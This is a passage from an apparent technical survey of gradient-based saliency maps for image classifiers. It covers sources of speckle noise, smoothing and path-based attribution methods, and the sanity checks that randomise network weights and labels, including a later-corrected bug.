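Part of the noisy pattern within a single gradient map comes from the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling sends the gradient back only to the position that held the maximum, so a gradient of 1 for a two-by-two block becomes 1 at that position and 0 at the other three. Average pooling would give each position 0.25. In a flat area, the four values are almost equal, so a tiny difference determines which one receives the gradient.

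A filter's stride, the step by which it moves, can have a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its windows overlap at every second pixel. Those pixels affect two responses, while the pixels between them affect one. Even if all the weights were equal, the gradient along a row would be twice as large at the overlaps as between them.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured these effects by splitting maps into high spatial frequencies, which are patterns that change from pixel to pixel, and low ones, which are broad patches. Across 1,000 images, maps made from gradients contained more high-frequency variation than maps made by altering parts of the image and observing the output.

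Muzellec and colleagues then followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50. Its high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern can appear without training. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced it, and VGG-16 behaved in much the same way. This is the strongest causal evidence for any proposed source of noise, because they changed the suspected part of the network and the noise changed.

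Their claim that the high frequencies carry no information is less secure. They removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used what was left to predict how small changes to the image would alter the output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and much better than with a shuffled gradient or one set to zero. But the full gradient is accurate for any sufficiently small change, so the discarded part has to matter for some changes. For example, a gradient without high frequencies could miss the effect of adding a faint checkerboard to the photograph. The experiment therefore supports ignoring the high frequencies only for the changes it tested.

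Pooling cannot fully explain the noise either. Filtering had a weaker effect on a vision transformer, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect a different cause there. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. The texture lines up with the windows, which suggests that the architecture adds its own pattern to the map. The paper reports this from visual inspection and did not measure it.

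### Does the network use the scattered pixels?

All these explanations treat the speckle as a flaw, but it might accurately show that the network relies on scattered pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to refute that possibility. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10-pixel patch of random noise, which contained no information about the label. The resulting network was about as accurate as one trained without the patches, but its gradient maps were not blank over the patch.

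The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that carry no information about the right answer, which is an important warning for anyone using the map to find the object. It does not support the conclusion that the map is untruthful about the network. Although the patch was irrelevant to the task, its non-zero gradient means that it did affect this network's score, at least slightly.

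Kim and colleagues proposed that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. The gradient can reach a pixel only through a chain of active ReLUs, so if the background activates as many ReLUs as the object does, the map will not be blank there. To check whether the background affected the classification, they marked the object in each of 100 correctly classified images. They then removed activations in intermediate layers, either on the object or in the background, and measured the correct class's lead over the next-highest class. Removing object activations reduced that lead more than removing background activations did.

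They had less evidence for the other half of the argument, that background features pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features. They judged this by looking at feature maps and left measuring it to later work. They also acknowledged that some of the noise may not come from irrelevant features. Their hypothesis explains why a background is not blank, but not why two adjacent background pixels get different values.

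Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. On this view, a smoother map is easier to read but describes a simplified substitute for the network. They propose a way to measure the gap between the substitute and the network.

### Cleaner maps from adversarially trained networks

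The best evidence that the scatter is a property of the network comes from adversarial training. At each training step, an algorithm looks for the change to the image that most increases the network's error without changing any pixel value by more than a small limit ε. The network then trains on the altered image. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that structures from the photograph are visible in the gradient maps of robust networks, while the maps of ordinary networks barely relate to the image.

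Both networks' maps come from the plain gradient, so a fault in the method alone cannot explain the difference. Pooling and strides cannot explain it either when the networks differ only in their weights.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why these maps are sparse, meaning that a few pixels hold most of the total. Adversarial training implicitly penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, a form of what statisticians call ℓ₁ regularisation. The idea is easiest to see for a linear score with weights wᵢ. The most damaging change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, and the total drop is

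ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Suppose there are 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and each can change by at most ε = 0.01. Changing one value can lower the score by at most 0.00001, but changing all of them can lower it by about 1.5. Training a network against the worst change therefore penalizes the sum of absolute weights, which tends to push many small weights to zero.

In the sky example, such a penalty would fall mainly on the fluctuations. If the pixels' gradients are proportional to their attributions, the absolute values would sum to 1.0 for the signal alone and to about 8 with the fluctuations included. Removing the fluctuations could therefore eliminate most of the penalty while changing the region's total by almost nothing.

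*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured the effect on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The paper used the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal values and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Gini of plain gradient, ordinary | Gini of plain gradient, adversarial |
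|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The maps became sparser on all three, but only slightly on ImageNette, where the adversarial changes during training were also much smaller. Integrated Gradients maps became sparser too. But a sparse map can still be speckled. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its Gini index, so a map with a few bright patches can have the same index as one with scattered dots.

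Adversarial training also had mixed effects on stability. The maps changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image. However, the change in the map relative to the change in the logits was larger than in ordinary networks on all three datasets. Some of this increase may occur because adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small changes, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio even if the map changes no more than before.

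These results are compatible with both views of the speckle. Faint patterns scattered over many pixels may help ordinary networks classify photographs, and adversarial training may stop networks from using these patterns. The large drop in accuracy fits this view, although accuracy could also drop because adversarially trained networks have a harder task to learn. Alternatively, as Kim and colleagues argue, ordinary networks may respond to irrelevant pixels because nothing in their training discourages it.

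An adversarially trained network has different weights and makes different predictions from an ordinary one, so we cannot infer from its clean map whether the scattered pixels in the ordinary network's map affect that network's decisions. Testing this would require changing those pixels in photographs given to the ordinary network and checking whether its decisions change.

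## Do methods that clean up the noise explain the model better?

Researchers have proposed many ways to remove speckle without retraining the network. Some average several maps or add up the attributions in a region, and others change the path Integrated Gradients takes from the baseline to the photograph. The maps look cleaner, and on ordinary photographs they usually put more of the attribution on the object. There is much less evidence that they describe the network more accurately, and most of the methods violate at least one axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies.

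### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes a gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, n

Here M is the ordinary gradient map and each εₖ is an image of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. SmoothGrad therefore needs about 50 backward passes instead of one. It can also be combined with other gradient methods, but smoothing Integrated Gradients with 200 steps takes 10,000 passes.

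Sarpong and Commey note that, with enough samples, the average becomes the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average score over noisy copies of the photograph. For the function sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x) from the previous section, averaging with σ = 0.05 keeps 99.9% of the first term's slope and almost none of the second's. If the second term is a meaningless ripple, the smoothed slope is the better summary. But if a network uses a fine pattern, smoothing can remove it from the map.

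Some versions take absolute values before averaging, so the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Removing the signs also prevents fluctuations from canceling, so they stay in the map. The signed version keeps implementation invariance and sensitivity (b) but, like the plain gradient, lacks completeness.

The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range. A pure white pixel ends up brighter than white in half the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that images with out-of-range pixels add noise of their own, and puts the share of this noise as high as 12.6%. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with two later methods, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights instead of the photograph, and FusionGrad perturbs both.

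Smilkov and colleagues considered measuring a map's quality an unsolved problem, so they judged SmoothGrad only by eye, on Inception-v3 and a small network for handwritten digits. They also acknowledged that the method might sharpen maps for reasons other than noisy gradients, for example because noise affects some textures more than others.

### Adding up regions

XRAI scores whole regions instead of pixels. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, describe the following steps:

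1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour. Do this six times, from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap and no single division determines the result.
2. Widen each segment by five pixels so that it includes the edges around it.
3. Compute Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose out.
4. Start with an empty mask. Add the segment with the highest attribution per pixel, then the next highest, until the mask covers the image. The order is the ranking.

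This works well for broad regions because random fluctuations cancel within a segment, so the sky in the previous section's example would stand out clearly from an irrelevant background. But XRAI ranks segments by attribution per pixel, so it still ranks the animal's eye far above the sky, although the sky contributes four times as much in total.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also used functions of two pixels to show that attributions to single pixels are unreliable. Each function equals 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and takes random values below 0.5 at every other point of a coarse grid. Both pixels are essential at the peak, yet for some of these functions Integrated Gradients gives one of them zero. The sum of the two attributions is always right, but completeness guarantees this only because the two pixels are the whole image. In a photograph, a different integration path could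 still move attribution from one segment to another.

The neat outlines in XRAI's maps come from the photograph's colours, so XRAI would highlight tidy patches even if we gave it a map of random numbers. Averaging within a segment also breaks sensitivity (b), because a pixel that doesn't affect the network's output gets the same value as its neighbours. The attributions still add up to the same total if every pixel in a newly added area gets that area's average. XRAI requires two runs of Integrated Gradients plus the segmentation.

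Kapishnikov and colleagues designed a test in which XRAI scored 0.720 on Inception, compared with 0.703 for Grad-CAM, 0.601 for Integrated Gradients with the same baselines and 0.278 for a random map. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead. The test starts from a blurred photograph, restores the highest-ranked pixels and tracks the class score as the compressed image file grows. They measured file size instead of the number of pixels because counting pixels "heavily penalizes" methods that produce connected regions. A few pixels along an outline can indeed reveal more than the same number inside a patch of fur. But scattered pixels also compress badly, so measuring file size favours smooth maps.

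*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain a model that predicts which parts of a phone screen look tappable. The paper reports that people needed practice to read the heatmaps. For example, text next to a button could be bright because it affected the prediction for the button, even though the text itself was not tappable. The paper also notes that regions can hide details and that XRAI values are not comparable between images.

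### Blurring instead of dimming

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients follows a series of darkened photographs. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace them with blurred ones. If L is the photograph at blur level α, the attribution of a pixel is

Blur IG = ∫ ∂F(L)/∂L × ∂L/∂α dα, from α = ∞ (fully blurred) to α = 0 (sharp)

They argue that an explanation should come from removing information, and that a path can also add some. For example, a random-noise baseline creates patterns that were never in the photograph. Gaussian blur never makes a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. Under a few further conditions, such as treating all directions alike, it is the only blur with this property.

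Blur Integrated Gradients is still a path method, so it keeps completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It loses symmetry preservation, because two interchangeable pixels with different neighbours change at different rates. Xu and colleagues think this axiom doesn't suit images, since it ignores where pixels are. A fully blurred copy of the image serves as the baseline, although they say the method needs none. The user has to decide how much blur is enough.

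As the blur varies, a pixel's value changes at a rate proportional to the Laplacian, a standard edge detector that compares the pixel with its neighbours. The method multiplies every gradient by this rate, so it favours outlines, a bias towards shape that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. For photographs of steel arch bridges, most of the attribution built up at blur widths of three to six pixels. Blurs that narrow hardly change a pixel 20 pixels from the nearest edge, so the method is poorly suited to the interiors of large objects.

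The best evidence in the paper comes from a check on the network itself. For a carton that the network classified as "eggnog", Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and ordinary Integrated Gradients highlighted the top of the carton. Xu and colleagues found that the network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label seemed to matter to the classification. This is only one example, but it tests what the network uses rather than where the object is.

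### Letting the network shape the path

*Guided Integrated Gradients* starts at the baseline and computes the gradient. It then moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards their final values, computes the gradient again and repeats. Pixels with large gradients move later because their gradients may have shrunk by then. According to the paper, an ideal path would minimise the sum of the absolute attributions along the way, and moving the pixels in this order is a practical approximation.

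That aim treats effects that cancel out as noise, even when they are real. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the straight line gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5, whose absolute values add up to 2. A path that raises x₂ first and x₁ afterwards gives 1 and 0, whose absolute values add up to 1, the smallest possible sum. This cleanest path therefore gives x₂ no attribution, even though x₂ lowers the output.

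The method keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. The paper proves that it also keeps symmetry. Sarpong and Commey list symmetry as lost, but they describe a path that follows the steepest gradients, which is the opposite of the published rule. Linearity fails in general because two networks and their average can each have a different path. The method takes the same number of steps as Integrated Gradients, but each step depends on the one before, so the steps for a single photograph cannot be computed in parallel.

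The path can also wander far from the straight line. Anchors prevent this by forcing the path to return to the line at set points, and the paper suggests using 20. The table shows how well several maps matched human annotations, with a black baseline for those that needed one. The score is the chance that a map ranks a random pixel inside the annotated area above a random pixel outside it.

| Map | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Retinal images |
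|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, no network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| XRAI | 0.765 | 0.793 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

On photographs, every noise-reduction method improved on Integrated Gradients. On retinal images, where signs of disease can be only a few pixels wide, SmoothGrad and the unanchored path did worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network at all. Spreading attribution over neighbouring pixels raises a method's score when the annotated object is large and lowers it when the object is small, regardless of what the network computes.

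The paper also includes a test that uses no annotations. If a path starts at a photograph, passes through two random points and returns to the photograph, each pixel's attribution should be zero, because the average over all such loops is zero. On three networks, the guided path's squared error was between 20% and about 30% of the straight line's. But the guided path is meant to produce smaller attributions, which also lead to smaller errors.

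### From coarse patterns to fine ones

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* sets the path before running the network. For each colour channel, it puts the differences between the photograph and the baseline in a table and applies singular value decomposition, which splits the table into simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The path introduces the largest patterns first. In photographs these tend to be broad shapes, while the smallest tend to be texture and noise. A setting called overlap, normally 0.4, controls how much successive patterns fade in together. At 1, the method becomes ordinary Integrated Gradients.

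An image of four pixels, three white and one black, has two such patterns:

| Pixel | Black baseline | After the first pattern | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The black pixel brightens and then darkens again, so it can receive attribution, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives it zero. That could help with black objects. But the top two pixels no longer brighten together. If the score is their product, they are interchangeable, and the straight line gives each of them half the attribution. When the patterns enter one after the other, the top left pixel gets 0.28 and the top right one 0.72.

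The paper says that the method preserves symmetry, but it proves a different property, which concerns flipping or rotating the whole image when doing so does not change the network's score. The method satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It also satisfies linearity, because its path does not depend on the network. The method took 1.21 seconds per image, 16% longer than Integrated Gradients.

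On ImageNet it had the best DiffID score, the measure based on inserting and deleting pixels, among ten methods on three networks. On photographs of pets and flowers it won on most networks but not all. These results used an all-zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, for the guided version and for the new method. The paper's comparison of baselines on ResNet-18, described earlier for ordinary Integrated Gradients, also covered the other two methods:

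| Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

With a blurred baseline, the new path's lead over the straight line shrinks from 0.189 to 0.010. The paper reasonably cites the small variation in the new path's scores as a sign of robustness. But the smaller lead also means that a user can get most of the improvement by keeping the straight line and changing the baseline.

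The paper notes that a path that is optimal by its definition does not guarantee a faithful map, and it supports its case with other tests. The method also did best when a network was retrained without the highest-ranked pixels, and its brightest pixel fell on the object slightly more often than Blur Integrated Gradients' did.

### Sharing out each step

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, the method of Myana and colleagues, keeps the straight line but changes how the pixels share each step. If the score rises by 0.02 between two images on the line, the method divides that 0.02 among the pixels using the weights

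wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of pixel i and τ is a setting called temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so an erratic gradient has little effect. A low one concentrates the credit on the pixels with the largest gradients. The weights always add up to 1, so completeness holds. The method needs no extra runs of the network, and each step takes at most about 25% longer than in Integrated Gradients.

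The method satisfies neither Sensitivity (b) nor Linearity. It violates Sensitivity (b) because a pixel with a gradient of zero still has a positive weight. For example, if a network returns x₁ and ignores x₂, the ignored pixel gets 42% of the attribution at the recommended temperature of 3, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Squaring the gradients also discards their signs. In the earlier example at (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5, but this method gives each pixel 0.5, as if x₂ had raised the output.

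Myana and colleagues report maps that are far more stable when the photograph changes slightly. On ResNet-101, the largest change was about 8,000 times smaller than for Integrated Gradients. This compares absolute changes, and a map with small values can only change by small amounts. When they divided by the size of the map's values, the change was still about 28 times smaller, which is a large advantage.

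Their noise score has a similar problem. It kept improving as they raised the temperature, even though the map becomes a uniform, uninformative grey at very high temperatures. They warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness, and they chose a temperature at which the other scores were also near their best.

### Patterns instead of pixels

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) attributes the model's output to wavelet patterns instead of pixels. A wavelet transform describes a photograph as a sum of patterns, each with a position and a scale, from coarse shapes to fine texture. The photograph can be rebuilt exactly from the strengths of these patterns, so backpropagation can continue one step past the pixels and give a gradient for each pattern. The gradient for a coarse pattern is a weighted sum of the gradients at many pixels, so fluctuations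 can cancel as they do in XRAI, but without segmenting the image.

Because the wavelet transform is linear, a straight line from zero in wavelet strengths gives the network the same series of images as a straight line from an all-zero photograph. Integrated Gradients therefore divides the same total among the wavelet patterns as it did among the pixels, so completeness still holds. The computation required is also about the same.

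On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an EfficientNet, the method scored 0.447 for insertion, where higher is better, against 0.113 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.364 for Grad-CAM. The maps also show which scales matter. Kasmi and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse patterns than an ordinary network did, which agrees with earlier work using other methods.

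### Cleaner maps and more faithful ones

Myana and colleagues compared several methods on the same networks, so we can check whether cleaner maps also do better on other measures. These are their results for ViT-Base, a vision transformer. IDGI is an earlier method that divides each step in proportion to the squared gradients. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence returns as pixels are restored in the map's order of importance. Higher is better in every column.

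| Method | Noise score | Overlap with the object | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 7.2 | 0.054 | 0.535 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.3 | 0.115 | 0.367 |
| IDGI | 10.2 | 0.007 | 0.692 |
| Entropy-Regularized | 19.3 | 0.120 | 0.693 |

SmoothGrad's maps were less noisy than those of Integrated Gradients and overlapped the object twice as well, but SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six ImageNet networks. This score measures how much of the network's confidence returns as the highest-ranked pixels are added back. IDGI and the entropy-regularized method had almost the same insertion score, although their noise and overlap were very different. Most of the improvement in insertion over Integrated Gradients therefore seems to come from squaring the gradients, which IDGI already did, and not from the extra smoothing.

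The new method beat its best competitor by only 0.44% on average across their ImageNet networks and three such tests. Myana and colleagues reply that these tests use only the order of the pixels, so they cannot detect noise that leaves the order unchanged. That is true, and insertion and deletion tests have other flaws. But the main evidence that the smoothing improved the explanation is then overlap with the object, and a classifier may rely on something outside the object. The overlap score also penalises maps in which a few pixels are much brighter than the rest, because it scales each map by its brightest pixel and then counts the pixels above a series of thresholds.

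The rankings also change from one paper to another. The guided method had a better deletion score than ordinary Integrated Gradients on all three ImageNet networks in the Spectral Integrated Gradients paper, but a worse one on all six in the comparison by Myana and colleagues. Both papers used 200 steps and a black baseline, but they tested different networks and implemented deletion separately, so a user with another network can't tell from these scores which method to prefer.

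## Do the maps change when the model's learning is destroyed?

Tests that insert or delete pixels give conflicting results about which saliency method is best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and five colleagues examined the more basic question of whether a method's maps depend at all on what the network has learned. They destroyed a network's learning and computed its maps again. Some methods produced very different maps, but others still produced maps that showed the same bird.

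### Random weights and shuffled labels

Everything a classifier has learned from its training data is in its weights, so if we replace them all with random numbers, it can only guess. A map that stays the same after this did not depend on anything the classifier had learned, so it can't help anyone find out why the classifier chose a label or where it goes wrong. The map might still reflect the network's architecture, because convolutions process a picture in a particular way even before training, but users rarely want to know about that.

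This reasoning can only rule a method out. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with the result. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but they would explain nothing. Researchers sometimes forget this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the test on a new image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that they highlight the parts of the image the model uses.

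The parameter randomisation test has two forms. In the cascading form, the researcher randomises the layer that produces the logits and computes the map, then randomises the next layer down as well and recomputes it, and so on until no trained weights remain. In the other form, the researcher randomises a single layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, to show how much the map depends on that layer.

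Adebayo and colleagues ran both forms on Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet. The full cascade took 17 steps: the logit layer, then eleven blocks that each combine filters of several sizes, then the five convolutional layers closest to the pixels. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. They also tested small networks, some convolutional and some with only fully connected layers, on Fashion-MNIST and on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits.

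In the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained the small networks until they got more than 95% of those images right. A network can only do this by memorising the images one by one, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produces the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps don't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

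Shuffling the labels is a weaker test than randomising the weights, because a network trained on shuffled labels has still learned something. One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* pointed out that the features that help this network memorise an image could also help a network trained on the correct labels classify it. If so, some similarity between the two networks' maps would be legitimate.

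### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and also with several measures. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. They calculated it once with the signs of the attributions and once with absolute values, and this choice can decide the outcome. Here are two invented maps of four pixels:

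| Pixel | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Random weights | −4 | −3 | 2 | 1 |

With absolute values, A ranks first in both maps, followed by B, C and D, so the correlation is 1. With signs, A falls from the highest value to the lowest, and the correlation is −0.2. The map therefore appears to ignore the weights when we compare absolute values, but to depend on them when we keep the signs.

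The comparisons on ImageNet photographs also used two measures meant to be closer to human vision. The structural similarity index compares the average, contrast and pattern of two maps in small windows. The other measure records the directions of the edges in each 16 by 16 pixel block of each map, then correlates the results for the two maps. Both measures used the signed maps.

To see what a low score looks like, they compared maps from 50 photographs with pure random noise. The average scores were within 0.005 of zero on every measure. But pure noise is a poor standard for a method like Integrated Gradients, which multiplies its gradients by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Two maps that share this factor will resemble each other even if their gradients are unrelated, so it is fairer to compare the maps with noise multiplied by the same factor.

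### What each method's maps did

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps both changed when the model's weights were randomized. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* counts both methods as passing, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's results depend on the data and the task.

Even within the 2018 experiments, the result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. Its structural similarity stayed near the top of the range, as did that of Guided Backpropagation, which failed the test. Grad-CAM's score probably stayed high because its maps are enlarged from a small grid. Within a window of a few pixels, any two such maps are smooth and so look alike, even if their bright areas are in different places.

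In the results Adebayo and colleagues published, Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, whichever network, dataset or layer they tested. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomized. The maps also remained similar to the originals by the rank correlation of absolute values and both visual measures. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The network's weights therefore had a large effect on which pixels counted for or against the label, but much less effect on how the maps looked.

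The label randomisation test produced a similar division. Maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlighted areas broke into separate pieces. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many attributions changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so they would have looked like a plausible explanation of a network that had only memorised random labels.

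### A bug in the Guided Backpropagation runs

The published results for Guided Backpropagation were partly wrong. Before publication, a reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. They should have differed, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In one example, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the Guided Grad-CAM map wasn't. The reviewer also asked whether Guided Backpropagation had been implemented correctly, because the draft described the method wrongly.

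Sixt and colleagues later repeated the test on VGG-16 and got different maps from those in the 2018 paper. They traced the difference to a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the early layers were randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues reran the experiments in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and issued a third version of the paper in November 2020. In a correction on the paper's code page, they withdrew the claim that Guided Backpropagation is completely unaffected by the weights. Randomising the higher layers still makes no difference to the map, but randomising the lower layers distorts it. Even when the whole network is random, the map closely resembles the photograph, as the image-recovery theorem by Nie and colleagues predicts for convolutional networks.

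They say their overall findings stand. This is right for the question of why a network chose one label, because the higher layers turn visual features into class scores and the maps ignore those layers. Sixt and colleagues found the same with working code, where the maps stayed identical when they randomised VGG-16's last layer. But the corrected result allows a more modest use of the maps, since they contain some information about the features the lower layers have learned.

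One example in the original paper may also need correcting. It compares two Guided Backpropagation maps of an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, one from a trained Inception-v4 and the other from a copy with random weights. The maps look practically the same, but the bug may have contributed to this.

### Multiplying by the photograph

Integrated Gradients doesn't change the backward pass as Guided Backpropagation does, so its maps must keep the look of the photograph for a different reason. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the pixel's average gradient. Randomising the weights changes only the gradient, and with a black baseline the difference is just the pixel's value in the photograph.

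A linear model shows the effect most clearly. If the score is f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w everywhere, so its average along the line is also w, and

IG = (x − x′) ⊙ w

where ⊙ means that each pixel's difference is multiplied by that pixel's weight. The second version of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* prints (x − x′) ⊙ w/2 instead, as does the conference version. The half is a mistake that comes from integrating αw, which averages w/2, instead of w. Completeness exposes it, because the attributions would then add up to only half of the change in score. The mistake does not affect the argument, since halving every attribution leaves the pattern of the map unchanged.

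Now suppose every weight is randomly 1 or −1, and the baseline is black. The plain gradient map is random noise. In the Integrated Gradients map, each pixel's attribution is its brightness with a plus or minus sign. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the map is exactly the photograph, whichever signs the weights have. If we chose the weights of two such models independently, the rank correlation would be 1 between their absolute maps and about 0 between their signed maps. This is an extreme version of what happened with Inception-v3.

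For this linear model, the map is also correct. When all the weights are the same size, a bright pixel adds or subtracts more than a dark one. The map misleads only someone who sees a bird in it and concludes that the model has learned to recognise birds.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the first factor is strong enough to have this effect in real photographs. They multiplied an ImageNet photograph by two unrelated images of random noise, which stood in for the gradients of two different networks, and compared the products. The products stayed similar even when the noise was strong. They concluded that such a method could return mostly the input when the gradients are noisy, which they usually are. A reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* thought the more fundamental problem was the special role of the value zero. That role is reasonable for digits, where black means no stroke,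 but not for ordinary photographs.

A more direct test is to leave out the first factor and use only the average gradient as the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this on an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. From the third step of the cascade, these maps looked random, while the ordinary Integrated Gradients maps still showed the photograph. Structural similarity to the original map was almost half as high without the factor as with it, and the signed rank correlation was close to zero in both cases. On digits with shuffled labels, the maps without the factor again looked random, but the ordinary maps kept the shape of the digit.

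They found a different result in language. They used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and computed an attribution for each word. The Integrated Gradients attributions changed when the weights were random, with or without the first factor. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. The numbers don't form a visible pattern as pixels do, and their positive and negative attributions largely cancel in the sum. The method is the same in both cases, so its tendency to preserve the input comes from applying it to pictures and displaying every pixel.

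Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the map both with and without the first factor to see how much of the visible structure comes from it. Without the factor, however, the attributions no longer add up to the change in score, and the map shows the score's average sensitivity to each pixel instead of how much the pixel contributed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also compares the methods with an edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor training data. For photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier, the edge detector's output closely resembles some of the saliency maps. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the closest maps, as measured by structural similarity, and their maps also changed least in the randomisation tests.

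The comparison shows how easily an edge drawing can mislead a viewer. Most of the edges in an image of a terrier are on the terrier, so a drawing of them looks like an explanation of the label "terrier". Someone who already knows the label will tend to see the drawing as confirmation, even though the program that made it has no information about dogs.

But a map that resembles the output of an edge detector could still be correct, because image classifiers do use edges, especially in their early layers. Several reviewers made this objection. One argued that the network with a single convolutional layer, which the paper uses to derive the outlines mathematically, is in effect an edge detector, so edges would be the right explanation for it.

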